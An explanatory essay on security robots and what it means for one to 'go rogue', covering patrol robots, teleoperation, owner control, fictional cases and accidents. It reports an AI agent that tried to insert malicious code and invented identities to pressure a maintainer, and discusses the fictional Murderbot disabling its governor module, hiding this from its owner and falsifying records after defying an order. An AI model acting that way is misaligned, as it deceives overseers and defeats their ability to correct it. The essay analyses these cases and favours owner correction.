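# Security Robots That Act Outside Their Owners' Control

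## What security robots do and who controls them

A security robot is a mobile machine that watches, guards or polices a place. Police forces and the operators of shopping centres, car parks and airports have leased or bought them since the mid-2010s, mostly to carry cameras around a site at hours when guards are scarce or expensive. The common ones roll on wheels, and some walk on four legs. Since about 2025, police forces, chiefly in China, have also put humanoid robots on the street. These have a roughly human shape, usually with legs, arms and a head.

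A security robot can act outside its owner's control because of a fault, because an outsider takes over its controls, or because its software selects a goal or method the owner never authorised. The scope for this depends on what the robot can sense and physically do, which decisions a person makes for it, and who besides the owner can send it commands.

### Wheels, four legs and two legs

Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company, makes the best-documented wheeled unit, the K5. Donaldson's *Knightscope K5 robot* lists a height of 164 cm, a weight of 190 kg and a top speed of about 5 km/h, a brisk walk. The K5 has four video cameras, a thermal camera and four microphones. Six lidars (laser rangefinders) and thirteen sonars measure distances, and software combines their readings with wheel rotation to build a map and track the robot's position on it. The K5 has a loudspeaker and strobe lights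 but no arms, and Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, rules out ever giving it weapons. About the only way it can hurt anyone directly is by running into them. Stairs can confine it, because it needs smooth ground and ramps no steeper than 20%.

Four-legged robots can climb stairs. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* recounts that the New York Police Department leased one with cameras, lights and a two-way communication system from its manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, and returned it in 2021 after a public outcry over surveillance. Police mostly want these robots to enter places before officers do. According to HuffPost Greece's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας*, the Athens municipal police have acquired one that can send back pictures from hard-to-reach places, and the US immigration agency ICE plans to spend up to $2 million on Boston Dynamics'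 Spot robots to inspect buildings before officers enter.

Robots described as "humanoid" can have wheels or legs. The fifteen traffic robots that police in Hangzhou, in eastern China, put on duty in May 2026 have police caps and arms that signal to traffic, but People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes them as having a four-wheel chassis. At the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November, the police used another model, Hangxing No. 2, which its maker DEEP Robotics (2026) describes as bipedal. Zhang's *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (2026) reports that it is 178 cm tall, carries lidar, a depth camera and a wide-angle camera, and can patrol preset routes. Legs let a robot climb steps and kerbs, but it has to keep its balance, so cutting the power is less simple than on a wheeled robot.

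Hands matter for control because many ordinary barriers, such as doors, latches and switches, stop robots that lack them. The Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, can change its own battery, according to IBTimes UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public*. Its owner therefore cannot count on a flat battery to end a patrol. However, Kok (2026), in *Could ‘robo-cops’ replace some traffic police roles in China?*, cites an April 2026 report by Merics, a German think-tank on China, which found that Chinese humanoids struggle with fine manipulation and multi-step tasks. One humanoid running a Beijing café could dispense hot coffee but needed a person to add the ice.

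A robot can influence people by speaking, without using force. A Hangzhou officer told the local newspaper that riders accept the robots' reminders more readily than reminders from human police.

### From a sensor reading to a movement

The remaining human-like ability is planning, and a single alert illustrates how much of it current robots have. Suppose someone is standing in a closed car park at two in the morning while a K5 is on patrol.

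eWeek's *New Robots Designed to Patrol Routes Security Guards Shun* describes a robot that builds its internal map during a training run of about half an hour when it is first deployed. Operators then edit the map and mark areas the robot must stay out of, and the customer sets the patrol schedule.

Knightscope's *The Autonomous Security Force* divides the response to a security event into seven levels. When cameras pick up a figure and recognition software classifies it as a person in a restricted area, software agents sort the event and close it themselves if it looks routine. Knightscope says 90% of old-style security alerts are noise. If the agents don't close the event, robots move towards it and automated voice warnings play. No person is involved until the fourth level, when an analyst checks what the machines have found. A supervisor then decides how far to escalate, a guard may go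 to the spot, and the police come last.

In that sequence, software decides which events a person hears about, and it moves the robot before a person has judged the situation. Knightscope is describing a product it wants to sell, so the sequence shows how the robot is designed to work, not how it has performed. San Antonio's airport tried a K5 for a month in 2024 and had trouble with the most basic part of the sequence. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the robot did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. The airport turned down a $21,000 lease for the following year.

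The Hangzhou robots follow a stricter procedure. When visual recognition software detects a cyclist over the stop line, the robot speaks a warning, and after three reminders without a correction it sends a record to the traffic police's early warning centre (Global Times, *China’s first robot traffic police squad begins operations, highlighting tech-driven management*, 2026). A person there decides on any penalty. The robot cannot fine or detain anyone, and Popa (2026), in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, points out that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. The robot's arm signals are eight stored gestures synchronised with the traffic lights.

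These robots contain a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The police say it is for conversation. For example, a tourist can press a button on the screen and ask for directions to the lake. The police do not say that it helps identify offenders or move the robots' arms.

A language-model planner is a large language model that turns instructions and sensor data into the robot's next actions. It receives an order in ordinary words ("find out why the side door alarm rang"), a description or image of what the sensors register, and a list of things the robot can do. It then produces a next step, such as driving to the door. Lower-level software turns that step into wheel or leg movements, and the model uses new sensor data to choose the next one. An owner can read the Hangzhou rule (three reminders and then a file) in advance, but nobody can list all of a planner's steps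 beforehand because it chooses them during the patrol.

Of the machines offered for security work, the Phantom humanoid from the San Francisco company Foundation comes closest to acting on its own, according to Foundation's description. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border* (2026) reports that Phantom's control system, Cortex, combines vision and language so that the robot can understand its surroundings and act in them. Foundation still wants human officers to make enforcement decisions.

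### Teleoperation, and why it is hard to spot

In teleoperation, a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance. The person watches through the robot's cameras and steers, while onboard software typically handles balance and foot placement. ICE has asked for remotely operated machines. *Robotic dog plays officer* (Zhao, 2026) describes a robot pulling an explosive device out of rubble with a person at the controls, at a police technology fair in Lianyungang in September 2026.

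Unlike Zhao, a passer-by usually would not know about the person. When a humanoid raises an arm at a cyclist, the movement looks the same whether somebody at a console moved the arm, a stored routine was triggered, or planning software chose the gesture. The voice is no better as a clue, because a K5's loudspeaker can play a recording, read out text that a supervisor has typed, or carry the live voice of a guard who may be, in the words of Knightscope's *See, Hear, and Speak*, "across the street or across the country".

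The best general evidence suggests that onlookers overestimate Chinese humanoids. Merics judged in April 2026 that these robots are still mostly pre-programmed or teleoperated and seldom act autonomously. iProfesional's *Evalúan el uso de robots cuadrúpedos y humanoides en la policía* (2026) reports that a police centre was testing two Chinese robots, one four-legged and one humanoid, whose patrol functions were not ready for public streets because the machines still ran on basic routines and factory-programmed movements.

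Sellers' descriptions can make security robots seem more autonomous than they are. Donaldson credits the K5 with "Level 5" autonomy, a term from the scale for self-driving cars, where it means driving anywhere in any conditions. A robot that keeps to smooth ground on a site it has already mapped falls well short of that, even if nobody is steering it. *Humanoid Robots Patrol Colombia's Capital to Deter Crime* (Freixes, 2026) quotes Vicente, a humanoid guard in Bogotá, explaining its mission to reporters in fluent sentences about "multispectral threat analysis". This fluency shows that someone gave the robot a way to produce such sentences, but it is weak evidence of anything else. Similarly, a video of a robot lunging at a crowd reveals little about who or what chose the movement. The control logs would show that, but bystanders do not have them.

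### Who can command the robot

The owner is the person or organization with the right to decide what the robot is for, even if they only lease it. The operator directs or supervises it from day to day, on site or remotely. Often the manufacturer also has remote access to the robot, and a monitoring company watches its alerts.

K5 contracts show how these roles can overlap. The customer pays between $650 and $5,500 a month, and Knightscope keeps legal title to the robot. The customer can use a web page to change the patrol schedule, order the robot to park, set off an alarm, watch the cameras and talk to people nearby. Knightscope monitors the robot's condition, issues new software every two weeks and can replace the robot. It also runs the web page's server in its own data centre.

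Alerts go to the customer's staff by text, email or phone call. Customers who cannot watch around the clock leave that work to Knightscope's analysts, who can speak through the robot, coordinate the dispatch of guards and notify the people concerned. If the customer is a police force, emergency dispatchers or assigned officers receive the live feeds.

Knightscope advertises this arrangement as giving customers a single accountable party. That is sensible for a shopping centre with no engineers, but it gives the customer less control. The customer's order to park travels through a system that Knightscope runs, and a software update can change how the robot behaves without the customer's decision. Anyone controlling the robot remotely also depends on the mobile network. Li told Donaldson that connections dropped unexpectedly even in large cities, which forced the company to plan for backup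 links. While a link is down, the robot relies on its onboard software alone.

Chinese police forces control more of the operation themselves. *坂田机器人警务站正式投用 智能警务装备列装，与真人警力高效协同* (解 and 全, 2026) describes a robot police station in Bantian, a district of Shenzhen, where commanders watch live pictures from robots and drones on a large screen and issue orders through a dispatch platform. In Hangzhou, the traffic police helped develop their robots, studying 28 intersections and collecting more than 1,200 hours of traffic data. These accounts do not cover what remote access the manufacturers keep in either city.

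### In service, on trial and on paper in late 2026

Use of wheeled patrol robots has been declining in the United States. An investigation by the nonprofit outlet Proof News, published jointly with 404 Media, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) reported the count in August. Proof News relied on contract holders and news articles, so it probably missed private sites that never made the news. Knightscope advertises 434 clients, but it also sells fixed cameras and emergency call towers, so its figure is hard to compare with Proof News's count.

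The reasons for stopping were mostly ordinary. New York let a subway pilot in Times Square lapse in 2024. Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year trial in May 2026 after less than ten months. The robot had identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. Salem, Oregon, ran out of money for the three robots in its parking garage. Knightscope's robots have had accidents, but officials in these three cities did not cite a robot that defied its instructions. The company has since bought a human guard firm and now sells guard services and robots together. Its faster K7, with a planned top speed of 16 km/h, was still in development in November, when executives took analysts' questions about its rollout. *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* (Bosch, 2026) covers that discussion.

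China has gone in the opposite direction, and Hangzhou is the clearest working deployment. According to police and state media, its fifteen robots gave 11,897 warnings in their first three days, one every 1 minute 43 seconds. At that rate the warnings would take about 340 hours, far more than three days contain, so the police must have added together the hours of all the robots. By late June the running total was 647.7 hours. The police had said they would put the robots on regular shifts after the holiday, but if both counts use the same unit, the robots did more than half of their first eight weeks' work in that one holiday weekend, and each then averaged less than half an hour a day.

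Other Chinese cities have smaller deployments. Xinhua's *China's robot police patrol cities during Labor Day holiday* (2026) reports one robot at a junction in Kashgar and two in Ordos from the start of May. In Shenzhen, the Bantian station went into operational use in July with humanoids, wheeled and four-legged robots, drones and driverless patrol cars. NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force* (2026) reports that one of the station's humanoids is 1.38 metres tall and weighs roughly 40 kg. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots deployed in wide range of applications in south China's Shenzhen* (2026) has photographs of a humanoid directing traffic in the Futian district on 6 August. In November, before the city hosted a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, People's Daily Online's *Robots serve, patrol streets in S China's Shenzhen* (2026) again showed robots on patrol. The photographs and captions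 show that the robots were on the street, but not how long they stayed or how much they did unaided.

The most widely shared images from Shenzhen are even weaker evidence. In December 2025, EngineAI's full-size humanoid, the T800, walked beside special police at a tourist attraction. The authorities called this a demonstration and a technology test, not regular duty, according to Press.lv's *Робот вышел в патруль с полицией*. T800s joined a SWAT team on patrol again over the May holiday. The marathon robots in Hangzhou were also deployed for just one day, and the most detailed account of them comes from the company that built them.

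It is less clear whether Vicente is already in regular use in Bogotá. Freixes first says Vicente walks the corridors of shopping malls across the city, but later writes that malls should begin using it in the coming months, so the safer reading is that it is on trial. Dubai's police have a driverless four-wheeled patrol robot that recognises faces and number plates and sends alerts to an operations room. Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026) describes the upgraded version on an exhibition stand.

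The border projects are further from deployment. UBTECH won a $37 million contract to supply Walker S2 humanoids to the Fangchenggang crossing on China's border with Vietnam, where they are to guide queues, answer travellers' questions, patrol corridors and check container numbers. A December 2025 report described this work as still to come. CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026) reports that Singapore aims to have humanoids help with dangerous police tasks and prison work in 2028.

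Foundation has proposed using Phantom for surveillance on the southern border of the United States and says it has shown the technology to Department of Homeland Security officials. The department said in August 2026 that it had no contract, pilot or other agreement with the company. Phantom cannot yet handle bad weather.

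## What makes a machine rogue

A security robot is rogue when it does something its owner has not authorised and ordinary correction does not stop it. A robot that leaves its route but parks as soon as the operator orders it to has only malfunctioned.

Ordinary correction means using the controls an operator normally has: a new instruction, the order to park, the emergency stop, or a restart. If guards have to tip the robot over, ordinary correction has failed. This is a lower threshold than AI safety researchers use for loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways. It describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A patrol robot that ignored its stop button would rarely qualify, since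 people could fence it in and wait for the battery to run down, though it could still injure someone before then.

### Where the departure began, and whether correction ends it

After an incident, the owner needs to know whether a fault, an outsider or the software's own choice caused it, because the remedy depends on the cause. In a fault, a part or program fails to work as designed, as when a laser rangefinder misses a wall. Software can make an unauthorised choice of method or goal without any such failure.

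Suppose a robot with a language-model planner is told to find out why a side door alarm rang. If it cuts through an off-limits area because that route is shortest, it is pursuing the owner's goal by an unauthorised means. If it abandons this task and starts following a visitor without being asked to, it is pursuing an unauthorised goal.

Researchers have drawn similar lines for AI in general. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides malfunctions into misalignment, where a system's goals deviate from what people intended, and "pure malfunction", where it stops working as intended for any other reason. It has no separate category for interference by outsiders, because it counts misuse and hostile inputs as possible causes of both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats misuse separately, sorting risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, and notes that a misused AI system may function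 exactly as designed. This distinction matters for guard robots because a thief who has the password can misuse one that has no defect.

Faults and choices are harder to tell apart when software has learned its behaviour from data. An engineer could fairly call a planner's tendency to take shortcuts a training defect. A practical way to distinguish them is by the repair needed. Someone can fix a fault by finding the broken part or bug, whereas an unauthorised choice comes from working software that needs different training or tighter limits.

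The table combines the three origins with the two possible results of correction.

| Origin of the departure | Ordinary correction works | Ordinary correction fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | *Malfunction.* A robot with a bad map leaves the car park, then parks when ordered to. | *Rogue through a fault.* The robot keeps driving because the fault also blocks the order to park. |
| An outsider | *Brief intrusion.* A stranger steers the robot until the operator cuts off the stranger's access. | *Rogue through takeover.* The stranger has locked the operator out. |
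| The machine's own choice | *Overreach.* A planner sends the robot into a closed area, and it turns round when told to. | *Self-directed rogue.* The robot carries on regardless, or prevents the operator from switching it off. |

Only machines in the right-hand column are rogue, though in everyday use the word covers most of the table. *Going rogue* (Ahmed, 2026), a column for Fortune, discusses the word's use for AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI that acted well beyond the limits their makers should have set. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, found that one agent had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented online identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code. It apparently chose this method itself, which puts it in the bottom row. Its column is unclear, because the maintainer was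 not its operator and Ahmed does not report whether anyone ordered it to stop.

### Autonomous, disobedient, dangerous, conscious

People often treat these four words as near-synonyms of rogue, but a machine can be any of them without being rogue.

A Knightscope K5 circling a car park at night is autonomous in the sense that nobody is steering it, but it is following the schedule the customer set.

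The clearest standard for disobedience is in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude language models to behave. It allows a model to refuse an instruction as a conscientious objector, but not to use lies, sabotage or escape to prevent someone with the proper authority from stopping an action or pausing the model. A guard robot built to this standard might refuse to chase a child across a roof, but it would still switch off on request. Its refusal only withholds an action, and the owner keeps every means of stopping it.

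The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, is dangerous, but firing on a human's command does not make it rogue. Human Rights Watch (2012) described it as able to detect people in the Demilitarized Zone and to fire if a human gives the order.

No security robot is known to be conscious, so an example of a conscious robot that is not rogue has to come from fiction. In Martha Wells's novella *Artificial Condition* (2018), a humanlike "ComfortUnit" wants to kill its owner, a mine boss called Tlacey. Tlacey knows this but keeps the unit because a component called a governor module limits what it can do. In *Enforcing Machine Ethics* (2021), Slocombe and Dennis infer from the scene that the module restricts the unit's actions but not its desires. The unit has a mind and wants to kill Tlacey, but it is not rogue as long as it acts within Tlacey's orders.

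### Three episodes from the Murderbot Diaries

The novella belongs to the Murderbot Diaries, a series that Wells began in 2017. Its narrator is a "SecUnit", a guard made of machine parts and cloned human tissue that a company rents out to clients. It privately calls itself Murderbot. Its governor module punishes disobedience and will "fry" it, for instance, if it strays more than a hundred metres from its clients. Characters in the books generally call a unit rogue if its module no longer works. An AI that pilots a ship vouches for Tlacey's ComfortUnit because its module still works. Three episodes, discussed here in story order, show that this test is unreliable.

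The earliest incident takes place at a mining installation called Ganaka Pit. Another mining operation wanted to get its shipment out first, so it planted malware meant to shut down Ganaka Pit's hauling robots temporarily. The malware reached the security system instead and spread from there to the SecUnits, drones and other robots. Murderbot and the other SecUnits killed 57 people and attacked each other. The ComfortUnits on site, which the malware had not affected, decided to stop the massacre by resetting the security system to its factory settings by hand, and died trying.

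Murderbot was rogue at Ganaka Pit, although it had not yet tampered with its governor module, because it was acting outside the control of the mine, its clients and the company that owned it. The saboteurs had meant only to stop the haulers, but they caused a fault that made the SecUnits kill people. Although outsiders caused the incident, it was not quite a takeover, because nobody was directing the SecUnits.

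Murderbot remembers little of this and later looks for the cause. It can think of only two explanations. Either it malfunctioned, killed people and then hacked the module, or it hacked the module in order to kill them. The ship's pilot replies that Murderbot has skipped a step, and rightly asks whether an outside influence used it to cause the incident and who benefited.

After the massacre, the company fitted Murderbot with a new governor module. Murderbot worked out the codes from a download of company specifications and disabled the module to avoid losing control like that again. It then went back to work, and for some 35,000 hours, about four years, it guarded clients and watched serials. The company did not notice that the module was disabled.

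Murderbot was not rogue to its clients in those years, because it did the job they had hired it for. It was rogue to the company, which had not authorised a guard to disable the module that corrects it and could not use that module to put things right. Four years of good conduct are evidence about what Murderbot will do next, but they do not outweigh the tampering, because the company no longer had the control it thought it had, and the good conduct kept it from finding out. The ship's pilot asks why nobody checked the module periodically.

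The last episode comes from the short story "Compulsory" (2018). A miner called Sekai is in danger at the bottom of a shaft. HubSystem, the computer that runs the site, orders Murderbot to stay in position because a safety robot is on its way. The nearest one is 200 metres above, and Murderbot expects it to arrive too late to save her. Subterranean Press' *Compulsory eBook* describes the miner's trouble as technically outside Murderbot's responsibilities. Murderbot jumps down the shaft and saves her anyway, then alters HubSystem's records so that the rescue appears to have been ordered.

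If Murderbot had saved Sekai and reported it, it would have been disobedient, and the mine could have reprimanded it or sent it back. Instead it falsified the record so that neither the mine nor the company could correct it, which makes it rogue to both. It could not be rogue to Sekai, because she had no authority over it. She is alive because it broke an order, so calling a machine rogue should not also mean that it acted wrongly.

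The falsified record would also violate Anthropic's standard. The jump probably would too, since the company prefers models to raise concerns or decline a task rather than take drastic action on their own. It prefers this because people cannot yet verify whether an AI's judgment is good enough to trust in such a case. Most readers will side with Murderbot, but Wells lets them follow its thoughts.

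### Rogue to whom

All three verdicts depend on whose authorisation counts, which varies in writing on AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that whole communities can lose control because AI companies' goals differ from theirs, even if no machine has disobeyed anyone.

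For security robots, it is better to define "rogue" in relation to the owner, who can be identified and has the controls. The drawback is that this definition excludes robots that do harm while obeying their owners. In the Murderbot books, the villainous company GrayCris uses constructs like Murderbot to commit murder for profit, but these units are not rogue because they are obeying their owner. A robot that a police force uses to harass people lawfully in a public square is not rogue either. Those people have a complaint against the police that better robot controls would not settle.

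Ownership can also be illegitimate. A robot that refuses to work for thieves who stole it has not gone rogue, since they were never entitled to command it. Under Anthropic's constitution, whoever steals a model likewise has no claim to its cooperation. Scientific American's *We’re Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells* describes the governor module as the means by which the company enslaves Murderbot, whom Wells's books clearly present as a person. If nobody can rightfully own a person, then Murderbot had no rightful owner to go rogue from, and "rogue" was only the company's word for an escaped slave. Wells says in the interview that today's language models are nowhere near that kind of mind, and the problem does not arise for a K5.

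### Authority given away in advance

In the 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a visitor called Klaatu lands in Washington with a robot, Gort. When a soldier shoots Klaatu in the arm, Gort melts the troops' weapons without hurting anyone, and stops when Klaatu orders him to, as Filmsite recounts. At the end, Klaatu explains that other planets created robots like Gort as policemen. According to the transcript in *my favorite farewell speech* (2013), he says they have given the robots "absolute power over us" in matters of aggression, and that "this power cannot be revoked".

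If Gort destroyed a planet for aggression, he would not be rogue, because he would be doing what his makers authorised. He would still be outside anyone's control, because the makers gave up their right to change their minds. Klaatu can call off a single attack, but neither he nor the planets he represents can dismiss the police force. If a later generation on one of those planets wanted to abolish the robots and the robots refused, it would be hard to call even that rogue, because the planets gave away the authority the robots would be defying. In "Farewell to the Master", the 1940 story behind the film, the robot turns out to be the master and Klaatu the attendant.

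An owner can lose control even if no robot goes rogue, by handing over authority without keeping a way to take it back. This is a good reason to check, before anything goes wrong, whether the owner can still correct the robots.

No one has built a robot like Gort, but the SGR-A1, a fixed gun post rather than a patrol robot, raises a smaller version of the problem. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), Samsung began developing it in 2006 and reportedly first tested it in the Demilitarized Zone in 2010. It has cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can spot a person up to two miles away by day. It can call out a warning, recognise raised hands as surrender, and fire a light machine gun at targets up to 800 metres away.

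The public evidence does not settle whether the gun can fire without a person's decision. In a "human in the loop" system, the gun waits for an operator's command. In a "human on the loop" system, it selects and fires on targets itself while an operator watches and can switch it off. The manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, has insisted on the first description. A spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". For the opposite view, Velez-Green cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin and a university report for the US Office of Naval Research that confirms an autonomous mode. He also quotes the leader of the Samsung team, who said in 2007 that a human "should" make the decision to shoot. Velez-Green infers that the robot could make it, but the remark is thin evidence on its own. He thinks that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to an autonomous mode even if the gun had one.

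Whether the gun has an autonomous mode would change how to classify a shooting. If it fired at an intruder without an operator's command, and Samsung is right that it has no such mode, something has gone badly wrong. But if the mode exists and the army had switched it on, the gun has worked as intended. Witnesses could not tell the two cases apart from the gunfire alone.

Velez-Green adds that Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to identify any human in the zone as an enemy because they reasoned that no civilians are there. The gun would therefore identify a lost farmer as an enemy. Shooting him would be terrible, but the gun would not be rogue, because it would be following an authorised rule. It would be rogue if it fired without authority and kept firing after the operator tried to switch it off. Velez-Green concedes that the operator might switch it off too late to save the first people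 it wrongly fired on, so even a gun that always responds to correction can kill the wrong person.

### The "arrested" robot in Macau

At about nine in the evening on 5 March 2026, a woman in her seventies was looking at her phone on a street in Macau when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. Video shows her shouting at it while it waves its arms. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026) quotes her as saying, "Are you crazy?" The robot had not touched her, but she felt unwell and went to hospital, and was later discharged. Two police officers led the robot away, one with a hand on its shoulder. Mok's *Robot ‘arrested’ after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau* reports that people online joked that the police had arrested it.

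Arora (2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, a commercial model about four feet tall, and reports that a man in his fifties was operating it remotely. It was not a security robot; it belonged to a tutoring centre that used it for advertising. The man told the authorities that the robot had stopped because the woman was blocking its way.

Accounts differ on what the police did with the robot. According to Lusa's *Macau* (2026), officers took it away to prevent further incidents. The police told the news agency AFP that they "did not seize" it, and Mok writes that it went back to its operator nearby. The officers most likely walked it a short distance and handed it over.

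The case does not belong in the table, because the robot never departed from what its owner had authorised. The tutoring centre wanted it on the street, and the man was testing it there. Correction was not a problem either, as the police asked him to pay attention to his surroundings when operating robots. If he had ignored his employer's instructions, the fault would have been his rather than the robot's. The video still looks like the arrest of a misbehaving robot, because the officers are leading away the robot rather than the man controlling it.

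### Does the word imply intention?

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in a post that Ahmed quotes that human-sounding language such as "going rogue" makes the challenge of controlling AI "much harder than it already is". Ahmed adds that such language suits technology companies, because a public that believes AI agents act on their own overlooks the responsibility of the people who built them. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, calls the result "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer, client and user can each blame another.

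The worry about projecting intention is well founded, since viewers of the film *Ex Machina* (2014) read murderous intent into its robots' actions. A robot called Ava whispers something to another robot, Kyoko, and their maker Nathan later ends up with a knife in his back. Several film scholars have written that Kyoko stabs him, but Slocombe and Dennis point out that he steps backwards onto a knife she is holding, and that Ava may simply have told her to stand there with it.

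A robot can be rogue without intending anything. The definition depends on what the owner authorised, what the robot did and how it responded to correction, all of which an investigator can check from the contract, the logs and a test of the stop button. For example, a robot that keeps driving because a fault has blocked its stop command is rogue, even though it made no choice. When a self-directed robot makes a "choice", this means only that its software selected one action among several it could have produced, much as a navigation app selects a route. The classification is the same whether or not there is any experience or desire behind the selection.

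Seth also makes the factual claim that the agents in the Anthropic case were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The AI Security Institute said the behaviour it found arose "without specific prompting". Ahmed's column doesn't make clear whether both are describing the same episode. If they are, they disagree about what caused the behaviour, and would still disagree if everyone dropped the word "rogue". Settling the question requires comparing the agents' instructions with what they did.

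The objection still holds for headlines, because newspaper readers do not have the definition in front of them. They cannot tell from "Robot goes rogue" whether a sensor broke, a stranger broke into the system or a planner picked a forbidden route. Naming the origin is more informative and makes it harder to leave out the people involved. Even in a self-directed departure, people trained the planner and decided to let it run a patrol.

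## Robots that malfunction or misjudge

A security robot most often departs from its owner's wishes by accident. It can misread its surroundings, lose control of its movement, or read the scene correctly and then respond badly. A robot that swerves when it should have stopped is not acting in a self-directed way, because it is still doing its owner's job using a permitted manoeuvre. Each kind of failure needs a different repair. For example, better cameras would not help a robot that detected a child and then steered the wrong way.

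### Misreading the surroundings

A patrol robot's software matches sensor readings to a stored map, or to categories such as "person" that it learned from examples. The match can fail when conditions differ from those in the map or the examples. For instance, a laser beam may pass through a glass door, and a crowd can hide the walls a robot uses to locate itself.

During a one-month trial at San Antonio's airport in 2024, a Knightscope robot was slow to respond to door alarms. A spokesperson told 404 Media that it also struggled to scan badges, communicate and find its way around. An onlooker could not easily tell a robot that got lost on the way to a door from one that never received the alarm, so the trial is good evidence that the robot did not suit the airport but weak evidence of any particular defect.

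The cause of Knightscope's best-known mishap is also uncertain. In 2017, one of its robots fell into a fountain in Washington, D.C. Li, the chief executive, told the New York Times that the incident was under investigation and that the customer would get a new robot free. 404 Media does not report what the investigation found. The robot may have failed to detect the edge, skidded, or had an error in its map.

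Some perception failures leave a robot standing still. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, one robot in a 400-metre race stayed on the start line while its two rivals completed a lap. Cao (2026) suggests in *机器人运动会上演花式摔倒* that the robot had not registered the starting gun. The failure did no harm in a race, but a guard robot that misses an alarm fails at its main job.

### Losing balance and failing to brake

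Unlike a wheeled K5, which stays upright when its motors stop, a two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance. Its software estimates how far and how fast the body is tipping, works out where the next foot must land, sends commands to the joints, and repeats this many times a second. If a foot slips or lands late, the next step has to correct a larger error, and eventually the legs cannot move far or fast enough to prevent a fall.

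A faster robot is much harder to stop in time. The distance it needs is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* is its rate of braking, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. Tiangong Ultra won the 100-metre final in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 metres per second. If it could brake at 3 metres per second squared (a figure chosen for illustration), it would need about 22 metres to stop from that speed. A K5 braking equally hard from its top speed would need about 30 centimetres.

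A few days before the Games, a humanoid crashed during a practice run. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video of the robot running past the finish line at top speed and hitting a cushioned wall. It then stumbles quickly backwards and falls, and sparks burst from its hip. Landymore could not independently confirm that the video was authentic, but footage from several angles suggests that it was.

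Kuai Keji's *运动会名场面！一机器人高速过弯刹不住撞上配电箱* (2026) describes the robot hitting a padded electrical box at a bend. Both versions may describe the same spot. Landymore mentions that another robot from the Chinese company Unitree had hit an electrical box against the wall in a separate practice run. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot Snaps In Half After Full-Speed Crash* (2026) reports that organisers put up the cushioning to limit damage after robots overshot the track. In all three accounts, the robot failed to slow down in time, but none explains what went wrong in its software or joints.

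Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that built Tiangong Ultra, told Yicai Global that motion control becomes extremely difficult at very high speeds (*Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails*, 2026). Tang gave current humanoids 60 points out of 100 and said the other 40 depended on stable control over long periods. Some teams may also have chosen speed over braking. When Xinhua asked why the sprinters kept hitting the wall, Gao Dawei, an engineer with one of the teams, said the team had accepted a compromise to get the most performance. If a team planned to let the wall stop its robot, the robot was doing what the team intended when it hit the wall.

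Unplanned falls were also common. Cao's account of the 400-metre heats for large robots is unusual because it includes the number of attempts as well as failures. Three of the four robots in the first three heats fell. In the eighth heat, a robot fell, got up, finished, and then hit equipment beside the track and broke apart.

A patrol robot moving at walking pace is much slower than the robots in these races, so the races are a poor guide to how often it would fall. Unitree's H2-X, a humanoid the company intends for security and emergency rescue, is a closer case. The company's video shows it kicking in a car door and lifting the front of a vehicle. According to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026), it lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in October, the day after its unveiling. Patrols rarely require side flips, but a guard robot strong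 enough to kick in a car door could injure a bystander if it fell.

### A correct reading and a bad choice

In 2016 a Knightscope K5 rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Silicon Valley. The company apologised for what it called a "freakish accident" and said the robot had veered to avoid the child, who ran backwards into it. News coverage put the robot at fault. Perlongo (2016), in *Mall security bot knocks down toddler, breaks Asimov’s first law of robotics*, wrote that the machine knocked the child over, and Fortune (2016) reported that it ran over a young boy.

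These versions differ on who ran into whom and point to different defects. If the robot never detected the boy, its perception failed, whereas Knightscope's account implies that the sensors worked and the robot responded badly. The company offered its account as an excuse, but a robot that had stopped could not have rolled over the boy's foot, even if he had run into it. Swerving works around a pillar or an adult walking in a straight line, but it is riskier near a toddler, who may change direction at any moment. The robot's sensor records would show which version is right.

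A robot can also detect someone but have no effective way to respond. At a campus in Tempe, Arizona, a security robot made by the company Daxbot ordered a man called Adam Pioth to leave the premises, and he filmed himself outwitting it. Shouting did not make him leave, and Pioth told 404 Media that the robots later stopped shouting at him. Instead, they would halt, look at him and move on very slowly.

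### Two videos that looked like rebellion

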